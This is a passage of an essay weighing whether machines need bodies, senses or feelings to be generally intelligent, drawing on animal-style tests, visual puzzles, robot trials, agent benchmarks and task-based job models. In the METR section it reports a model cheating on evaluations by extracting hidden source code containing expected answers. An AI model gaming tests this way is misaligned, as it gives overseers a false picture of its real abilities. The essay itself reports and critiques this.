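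Nobody can predict in detail what a person will do, and everything a computer runs has a mathematical description. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine can do a person's job without predicting that person. A simulation can also behave like a system without predicting it exactly. Weather models produce realistic storms, even though they can't predict where a storm will be in two months. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human behaviour keeps changing, so past data never fully represents it. This is a good reason to expect machines to make mistakes in new situations, but people make them too. One chapter of the book argues that machines will not master human language, and ChatGPT, which appeared a few months after publication, counts against that claim.

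The most general reply to both arguments is to imagine simulating an organism and its surroundings in full physical detail. The programmers would specify particles and forces, not the uses of an engine block. If a computer can approximate the relevant physics closely enough, the simulated organism should find new uses for the block just as a real one does. An objector would have to identify a process in living things that affects behaviour and that no computer can approximate, and nobody has found one.

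This reply shows at most what is possible in principle, since such a simulation is far beyond any computer we could build. Practical simulations have to leave things out, and those of the worm and the fly show how hard it is to know which things. So far, though, their failures seem to come from missing information rather than a limit on computation. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, for example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because the wiring diagram omits an electrical link between them, and the signal got through once they added a substitute by hand.

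Even if one of these arguments succeeded, it would not support building robots with senses and feelings, because computers would still run those robots. A successful simulation of an animal would refute both arguments, but it would not show that intelligence can do without a body, since the simulated brain would probably need a simulated one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* discusses how accurate that body would have to be. It describes one view that a fairly generic body would be enough, as long as it gave the brain working feedback from its surroundings and the brain could adapt to it.

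## How machines do on tasks that animals and small children manage

The programs that simulate worms and flies try to copy an animal's nervous system. Researchers can also ignore how an animal works and test whether a machine can do what the animal does. If machines stay narrow because they lack senses, feelings and bodies, they should do badly on tasks that animals and small children find easy, and newer models should do little better than older ones. Moravec's paradox also gives us reason to expect low scores, but not to expect them to last.

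### Tests designed for animals

In 2019 more than 60 entrants competed in the Animal-AI Olympics to build agents for tasks they would not see in advance. The tasks came from laboratory studies of animals. Each takes place in a simulated arena, where the agent, a small ball, has to collect green and yellow balls that stand in for food. It loses points as time passes and has to avoid red balls and red patches of floor. The organisers later released all 900 tasks as the Animal-AI Testbed, which has ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. At the first level, the agent only has to reach the food. At the third, it has to go round walls, up ramps or through tunnels. The eighth level tests whether it remembers food that has gone out of sight, and the tenth tests whether it can use objects as tools.

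In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared competition agents with 59 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. Children and agents did about equally well when they only had to find their way to food. The children did better at detours and at finding hidden food, and both groups did badly with tools.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each step the model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. The models solved some tasks at the two easiest levels and very few at the harder levels. The children did better at every level, and the models never did better than the ten best competition agents. Giving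 the models a worked example made no clear difference.

These results are dated, since all three models are more than two years old. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. A model saw nothing while its script was running, so it could turn past the food without noticing. Scripts also allowed only coarse steering, so the model often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then just missed it. It could use at most 30 scripts per task. The children steered continuously and could learn from one task to the next, whereas the models started afresh each time. Some of the failures were therefore due to poor steering, and Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been the main difficulty in some tasks.

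A newer test, *CheeseBench* (2026), gives language models tasks based on published rodent experiments. Nobody can tell a rat the rules of a maze, so it has to work out what to do from the rewards. The model has to do the same, because it gets no task-specific instructions, only a number for its reward. This is a better test of learning in an unfamiliar situation, although a model that has read thousands of papers about rats in mazes might recognise the situation anyway.

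### Puzzles for three-year-olds

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture puzzles of 22 kinds that need very little language or knowledge. In one, the solver follows tangled lines to match a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to their bins. In others, the solver finds the piece that completes a pattern, works out how a folded sheet of paper will look, or counts the blocks in a pile when some are hidden behind others.

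Sixteen adults scored 94.1 per cent on average. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. The adults counted every pile of blocks correctly, while no model got more than about a fifth of them right. Four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, also took 20 of the puzzles. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because there were so few puzzles and the children all came from one school, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

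Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. A person follows a line with their eyes, but when Gemini traced one to the bins, it described the line as curving down and running along the outside, then switched to another line where the two crossed.

Models released since then have closed much of the gap, but mainly when they have tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the open model Kimi K3, published a comparison of models that could write and run Python programs while solving the puzzles. The results appear in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* and in a ProPakistani report that names the models. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 per cent, close to the adults. A program lets a model enlarge part of a picture or measure it exactly, so these scores don't show that the models see as well as people do.

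In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the problem comes from the way pictures enter the model. Their program measures how much fine detail a picture contains and resizes the picture accordingly before the model receives it. Kimi K3's score rose from 55.1 to 74.1, even though resizing adds no information.

| Who solved the puzzles | Help | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | None | 94.1 |
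| Claude Fable 5 | Python | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Python | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Python | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Resized picture and zooming | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Resized picture | 74.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Zooming | 59.4 |
| Kimi K3 | None | 55.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 34.4 |

Zooming by itself raised Kimi K3's score by only about four points, while resizing the picture raised it by 19. Someone who thinks perception needs movement might count zooming as an action, much like moving one's eyes, but resizing is a fixed calculation in which the model chooses nothing.

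A further experiment by Zhan and colleagues identified part of the problem. They showed a model called Qwen 3.8 strips of between 6 and 20 objects, spread over ten visual tokens, each of which represents one patch of the picture. The model nearly always counted correctly when there were fewer than ten objects, but was right only 27 per cent of the time with ten, and never with more than ten. A simple classifier, trained to read the count directly from the visual tokens, was right every time. The information had therefore reached the model, but the part that produces the answer couldn't use it, and a body would not obviously fix that.

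The high scores also warrant caution. The puzzles have been public since early 2026, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 similar ones for training, so newer models may have had practice. Several of the test's creators also work at Moonshot AI. And because the children solved only 20 of the puzzles, the scores don't show which age group the new models have caught up with.

Some spatial tasks remain difficult for machines even with better pictures. A test called MMSI requires combining several pictures of a scene, for instance to work out where one object is in relation to another. An animal has to do something similar when it walks round a tree and needs to know where it left its food. People score about 97 per cent on MMSI. Zhan and colleagues gave it to four models from 2026, and none scored above 57 per cent, with or without resized pictures and the ability to zoom.

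### Whether the amount has changed

When someone pours water from a short glass into a tall one, the amount stays the same. Psychologists call this understanding "conservation". In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models for it with 192 videos in which someone spread out coins, moved a straw, reshaped playdough or poured a liquid. They matched each video with another that looked much the same but where the amount changed, for example because someone added a coin. A model that always answered "the same" would therefore get exactly half the questions right.

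The researchers gave 112 models 3 to 16 frames from each video and three possible answers. The models' average scores ranged from about 20 to 69 per cent, whereas six people averaged 98 per cent. Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. The researchers also counted how often a model was right about both videos in a matching pair. Guessing would get both right about 11 per cent of the time, but 82 of the models did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more than a third of the pairs right.

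The models seem to have learned from text that the answer to these questions is usually "the same". When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white pictures, the models gave that answer 86 per cent of the time on questions where it was correct. With the real frames, their accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. Adding more frames made no reliable difference, and instructions to reason step by step made the models worse at judging number and length.

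Small children also fail conservation tests. Most under about six say that the tall glass holds more, because the water comes up higher. They lack the principle and trust what they see, while the models apply the principle regardless of what they are shown. The people in the study also only watched, so this error doesn't show that the models would need hands to correct it. A supporter of the embodiment requirement could still reasonably take it as a sign that the models' knowledge came from books.

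The best models in this study date from 2025. A related test, VLMsAreBiased, suggests that the fault persists in newer models but is getting smaller. It contains pictures of familiar things with something changed, such as an animal with an extra leg, so a model that relies on how such things usually look will miscount. Zhan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 46 per cent without help and 61 per cent with resizing and zooming. Qwen 3.8 scored 62 and 89 per cent respectively.

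*CogGym* (2026) compares the answers of 50 models with people's answers in 258 experiments on human common sense, and finds the weakest agreement on video. It measures agreement by R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on pictures and 0.43 on video. Answers from one half of the human group predicted the other half's with an R² of at least 0.92 in all three formats. Newer and larger models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly here than in mathematics and programming. A model that avoids human biases also scores lower, so a low score doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

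### Training a model to remember hidden objects

Infants as young as three and a half months expect an object to keep existing when it passes behind something. Models that generate video often get this wrong. In their videos, a ball may roll behind a screen and never come out, or pass through a wall. These errors matter for robots because many engineers hope to use such models as world models, which predict how a situation will change.

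Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tried to teach object permanence directly. They wrote 150 programs that each animate one kind of scene, such as three balls rolling into a tunnel or a turntable carrying three cups, one with a ball under it. Each program produced 10,000 clips that varied in colour, lighting and other details. They used the clips to train an existing Nvidia video model to generate the second half of a clip from the first. In the second half, the hidden object reappears or the moving one hits something.

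Twenty people then compared its results with those of 13 other models, two at a time, without knowing which model had produced which clip. The researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that people prefer a clip from A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The trained model came third with a rating of 1,680. The next best model that also continues a clip from its last frame was rated 1,457, which implies that people would prefer the trained model to it about 78 per cent of the time. The trained model did best with objects hidden behind a moving screen, where it came first, and worst with collisions, where it came eighth.

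This is promising, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because Zhang and colleagues left the original Nvidia model out of the comparison. The test clips also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the model had already seen every kind of scene. It might fail on slightly different scenes, since Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that a model could master one task with coloured blocks and fail at a very similar one. The ratings rank the models but don't measure how often a hidden ball comes back.

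The two models that came first, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, are in some ways better evidence. They had no training on these scenes, yet people liked their clips at least as much. Neither has a body, and both learned to generate video from recordings. However, they had more freedom, because they could redraw the whole scene instead of continuing from the last frame.

### How a robot model produces movement

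A model can correctly report that a ball is under a cup and still be unable to pick the cup up. Vision-language-action models, which control robots, have to do both. They receive camera images, an instruction and often the current angles of the robot's joints, and they produce the next sequence of motor commands.

Engineers have two main ways of getting commands out of the network. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided each kind of movement into 256 steps and treated every step as a token, so the model wrote out movements as if they were words. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a smooth movement. In training, the engineers take a recorded run of commands *A*, mix it with random noise ε, and have the network predict the difference between the two:

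$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1 - \tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad v(A_\tau, o) \approx A - \varepsilon$$

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The network's prediction is *v*, and *o* stands for the images, instruction and joint angles. To move the robot, the model starts with noise and takes ten steps:

$$A_{\tau + 0.1} = A_\tau + 0.1\, v(A_\tau, o)$$

The result is a run of 50 commands, enough for about a second of movement. If some people in the training data reached round a vase to the left and others to the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the vase. π0 avoids this by starting from noise, so different random numbers send the hand to one side or the other.

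### Robots in homes they have not seen

The most relevant trials take place in unfamiliar homes, because a robot that works only in its own laboratory is a narrow expert. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets, but made many mistakes. The company found that after training in about 100 different places, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Its abilities generalise to new rooms, but not to entirely new kinds of chore.

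In November 2025 the company reported that another version, π\*0.6, had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It had learned partly from its own attempts and partly from people who took over when it went wrong. The training also used a value function, which estimated how far the robot was from finishing, so that the model could learn which movements had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the robot's speed and roughly halved its failures. Sutskever compared emotion to a value function, and the robot's value function guided its learning without anything like a bodily feeling.

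Independent tests have produced weaker results. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in their own laboratory, and on average it got less than halfway through a task. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, consisted of 50 household chores in simulated homes. The winning team started from π0.5 and scored 26 per cent, even with partial credit for unfinished chores.

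Humanoid robots get more attention, but much of the evidence about them comes from companies' own videos. In January 2026 the company Figure showed one of its robots emptying and refilling a dishwasher in about four minutes without help, but a video of one success doesn't reveal how many attempts failed. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's household robot NEO in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby refrigerator and five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

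### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose robots of the 1980s had no central model of the world, is now one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that the companies building them are collecting the wrong data. Engineers could train programs to recognise speech and label pictures because they had good recordings of sound and light. Most humanoid companies train on videos of people using their hands, or on the movements of people steering the robots. Neither kind of data includes what the hands felt, and there is no established way to record touch on the same scale.

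A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long and fumbled repeatedly.

The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but the participant did eventually light the match. For many years, surgeons have sewn up wounds by watching the thread and tissue on a screen, using robotic instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch. They had first learned to sew with their own hands, which fits the causal reading of the embodiment requirement. A machine might learn from the surgeons' recorded movements instead. Brooks is probably right that robots without touch will not match human hands at tasks where the object is hidden from view, such as finding a key in a pocket. His argument is weaker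 for folding shirts, which robots already do mostly by sight.

One of robot developers' three replies is to collect far more data. The company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recordings of robot-style object handling, and that performance improved predictably with more data and larger models. But collecting more recordings won't add information about touch if the recordings don't capture it.

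Robots can also be trained in simulation, where a program can calculate the force on every fingertip. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, but the real hand finished the hardest scrambles only 20 per cent of the time. Simulated contact between soft or slippery things is still less accurate than simulated walking, which may be why robots trained this way now walk much better than they handle objects.

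Developers also hope that robots can learn how the world works from ordinary video. In 2025 Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot data. It could plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, but took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. Video can evidently replace much of a robot's physical experience, though so far only for simple movements.

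Some companies have also begun to accept Brooks's point. Figure says the fingertip sensors on its latest robot can detect a weight of three grams.

### Hands, batteries and intelligence

A robot can fail at a chore because of its body or its control program. One way to tell which is to have a person control the same robot. If the person also fails, or is just as slow, the fault is probably in the hands, the cameras or the connection. Those are probably why NEO took five minutes at the dishwasher, since a person was controlling it. Short battery life is also a problem of the body. NEO runs for about four hours on one charge, according to 1X, and this limit makes it less useful but no less intelligent. An arm bolted to a kitchen counter avoids the limit because it can be plugged in.

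In 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built ALOHA, a cheap pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch. People controlling the arms could thread a cable tie and bounce a ping-pong ball on a paddle. Simple grippers are therefore good enough for many household chores, and robots with such grippers that still fail at them usually need better control.

The trials in Pennsylvania included failures of this sort, in which the model froze partway through a task. Its movements were based only on the current images, with no memory of what it had already done, so if a scene looked the same before and after a step, it had no way to determine whether to go on. A better hand would not have fixed this, since people had steered the same kind of arm through whole tasks to record the training examples.

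## Whether machines that displace human tasks are narrow experts

Robots still do few household chores reliably, while programs without bodies already do a good deal of office work. A supporter of the embodiment requirement can explain this by saying that each program is a narrow expert, and that machines can take over nearly every task without any of them becoming general.

Chess engines are the standard example of a narrow expert. They have been stronger than any human player since the mid-2000s, but they can't play draughts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predictions. But AlphaFold can't decide which protein is worth studying or what experiment to do next.

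A machine can be better than everyone at a task without putting many people out of work, as was the case with both programs. Chess professionals still earn a living because audiences pay to watch people play, and biologists who no longer spend a year on one protein's shape can study what the protein does.

### Many services instead of one agent

The fullest account of an economy of specialised machines comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer who was then at Oxford. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, complained that studies of very advanced AI usually imagined a single mind pursuing its goals, an idea they had borrowed from idealised models of human decision makers. He suggested looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides, gives the argument in outline:

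1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development is a collection of tasks.
3. AI systems can automate human tasks, including these.

Therefore AI development will increasingly automate itself, until it can supply almost any service that people want.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan. One service collects examples, another designs and trains a network, and a third tests it. The resulting program reads this kind of scan and does nothing else. In a talk at the EA Global conference in 2018, Drexler said that agents are useful products of such a technology but not central to it.

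A working system of the kind Drexler describes would be a counterexample to the embodiment requirement. The hospital's program is narrow, but the services that produced it could also produce a program for the next scan, or for tax returns. Drexler counts this automated development of services as general intelligence, and none of the services needs a body or feelings. Anyone who uses his picture to argue that machines will stay narrow has to explain why automation would stop before it reached research and development.

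*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early reply by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler, expresses scepticism about many of his conclusions. One difficulty is that somebody has to combine the services and judge the result. A firm that gets its translations from one service and its legal advice from another still needs someone to notice if a translated contract no longer means the same thing. A single system that knows both the languages and the law has an advantage in catching such errors.

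In 2023 Drexler thought that his abstract model still fitted events quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. The model fits only partly, because although AI companies sell separate services for programming, search and customer support, the same network often underlies all of them.

### A job with ten tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask what happens when machines take over some of them. Suppose a technical writer has ten tasks for each manual, such as interviewing the engineers, drafting the text and arranging the printing. Each takes four hours, so a manual takes 40. Her employer then buys software that does six of the tasks, and she spends four hours checking its work. The hours of human work in *Q* manuals are

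$$H = Q\,\bigl[(n - k)\,t + c\bigr]$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* the number that the software does, *t* the hours each task takes a person, and *c* the hours of checking. A manual now takes 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so the writer can produce twice as many. If the firm used to sell ten manuals a month, which took 400 hours, its need for writers depends on how many it can sell once they are cheaper to produce.

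| Manuals sold per month | Hours of human work | Change from before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | Half as many |
| 20 | 400 | None |
| 30 | 600 | Half as many again |

The four remaining tasks also limit how much automation can increase the writer's output. Even if the software made no mistakes and needed no checking, she could produce only 2.5 times as many manuals as before, because those tasks would still take her 16 hours.

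David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that wages tend to rise when machines take over the easier tasks in a job, because fewer people can do the rest, and to fall when machines take over the tasks that required expertise.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes what may be an example of the second kind. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would get the work, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have begun giving less weight to expertise and more to price.

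The formula does not depend on how general the machines are. Six programs that each do one task have the same effect on *H* as one program that does all six. A very general machine might displace nobody if it costs more than the writer or if checking its work takes longer than doing the task without it. Counting lost jobs is therefore a poor way to find out whether machines are narrow.

### Games without instructions

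The same language model can draft a contract, debug a program and translate a poem, but this range could still come from thousands of narrow skills, each learned from examples in its training data. If so, the model should fail at tasks unlike any of those examples.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, for the model OpenAI released in September 2026.

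The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table gives the scores in per cent at different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

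| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Sol had also improved a great deal when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol, which had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics, completed all six levels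 with OpenAI's harness.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Someone who kept forgetting everything except her notes would probably also struggle with an unfamiliar game.

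ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their moves. On 96 per cent of the levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. It described the games to itself in a compact shorthand it had made up, with symbols for objects, rules and unfinished plans. Astra acquired new skills with little experience of each game, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence. But his definition also takes account of a system's prior knowledge, and Astra had an enormous amount of training.

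A bundle of narrow skills is a poor explanation for these results. One of the skills would have to be learning the rules of new games, and a machine that can do that isn't narrow in the way a chess engine is. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar public games, but the test used others. A better objection is that all the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and wait for the player to move. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim Astra is AGI.

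### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has a measure that is closer to paid work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. The researchers time people on many tasks, run the model on the same ones, and fit a curve:

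$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is five hours and β is 0.86, the model should complete half of the five-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the 25-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

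In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recently they have doubled about every four months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used.

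The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Cheating this way takes considerable skill with computers, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the task as intended.

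The tasks also come from software, where a program can usually check whether a solution works. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly at programming. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

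In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. Real work is messier than a test, but employees choose which work to give a model, and they may hand over harder jobs as it improves. This would hold down its success rate, so Naam's data probably understate the progress.

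### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers many more kinds of work. It describes 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs, music and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

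| Agent | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent in 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25 |

The last three scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboards in October 2026. Opus 5.5 succeeded at 51 of the 240 projects, one more than Astra.

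Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the rise came partly from improvements to the test setup. The first agents had a budget of 30 dollars per project. Fable 5 had 150 dollars and up to 24 hours, could use more than 30 professional programs, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft. But the models have clearly improved too, since Fable 5 did about twice as well as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, or better, and both of those had much the same setup with a smaller budget.

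An agent can also be skilled and still have a low automation rate, because one bad part can spoil a project. Suppose each project has ten parts, all of which must be good enough, and an agent gets each part right with independent probability *p*. It would then complete a share $p^{10}$ of the projects. An agent that got 69 per cent of the parts right would complete about 2.5 per cent of the projects, and one that got 86 per cent right would complete about 22 per cent. Real projects don't divide up so neatly, but the calculation shows how an agent could do most of the work and still fail most projects. Among the first agents' failed projects, 46 per cent were of poor quality and 36 per cent were incomplete.

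The index also sets a high standard, because its projects came from 358 freelancers and an agent has to match whichever specialist did each job. Few people could edit a film, draw a floor plan, restore a recording and design a ring, all to a professional standard. One person who attempted all 240 projects might well score below 21 per cent. The index is therefore good evidence that models can't yet replace most freelancers, but weak evidence that they are narrower than a person.

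Unlike in METR's time-horizon results, the agents didn't do worse on these projects when the work had taken a person longer. They took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music or testing a game that runs in real time. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't work for such varied tasks.

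### Uneven progress or narrow skills

A model can score much higher on one kind of task than on another. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 99.2 per cent on a test of software engineering and 55.4 per cent on a test of intuitive visual reasoning. The second score is the highest on its leaderboard, so the test is hard for other models too. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests may differ in how hard they are for people.

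In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its three-dimensional model of the room was a crude, misshapen block. Reviewers noticed this when they opened the file. An automated judge missed so many faults of this kind that it estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at nearly three times the true figure.

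Users report similar problems with judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a blog post about a newer version of Astra, Zvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's assessment, though he says most of the feedback has been negative.

Training offers a simpler explanation than a lack of emotion for why the same models are excellent at programming and poor at designing useful tests. Developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, because a computer can check the result. Good judgement is much harder to reward, because it may take months to prove right. Someone who thinks intelligence needs emotion may still be reminded of Elliot, who did well on tests but couldn't run his own affairs. Both explanations could be partly true, since emotion may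 be one way people get feedback on decisions whose results are a long way off.

How models improve is also evidence about whether their skills are narrow. If machines mastered one small group of tasks after another, each group should go quickly from mostly failure to mostly success while the others hardly changed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 assessments of how well language models did these tasks. The paper found little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Models had mostly improved gradually and across a broad range of tasks.

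This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines take over work one narrow skill at a time. However, Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly do. Their results support broad ability across those tasks but don't show that it extends to drawing, music or plumbing.

Language models are therefore better described as general but uneven than as narrow experts. They can do a wide range of tasks, learn unfamiliar games, and improve at many things together, but they also have large gaps in ability that no competent adult would have.

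### Whether digital generality is enough

The paralysed physicist's case shows that a system could be general across digital work and still lack animal-level generality. In practice the two may overlap, because some jobs done entirely on a computer require the continuous watching and acting that animals are good at. To design a ring in a three-dimensional drawing program, a person looks at the screen, moves the mouse, sees what has changed and corrects mistakes. An agent does the same with screenshots and clicks, but much more slowly. According to the Center for AI Safety, operating professional software is still among the weakest skills of current agents. Testing a real-time game is harder still, because the game keeps changing while the agent decides what to do.

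More practice with screens is more likely to fix these failures than a body is. The automation rate rose from 2.5 to 21.25 per cent in about a year, although none of the agents had a physical body or anything like hunger. That much progress would be surprising if the lack of a body caused the failures. A supporter of the embodiment requirement could still reasonably treat them as support for the part about senses and movement.

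### What has happened to jobs

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI tools had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. The task model offers an explanation. If writing code takes a share *s* of the work on a program and the tools make it 2.8 times as fast, output grows by a factor of

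$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/2.8}$$

This comes to 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. The measured gap is therefore roughly what we would expect if programmers spent a little over a third of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. But coding activity is only a rough measure of speed, and some of the extra code may have been of little use. The flat downloads suggest that demand was also a limit.

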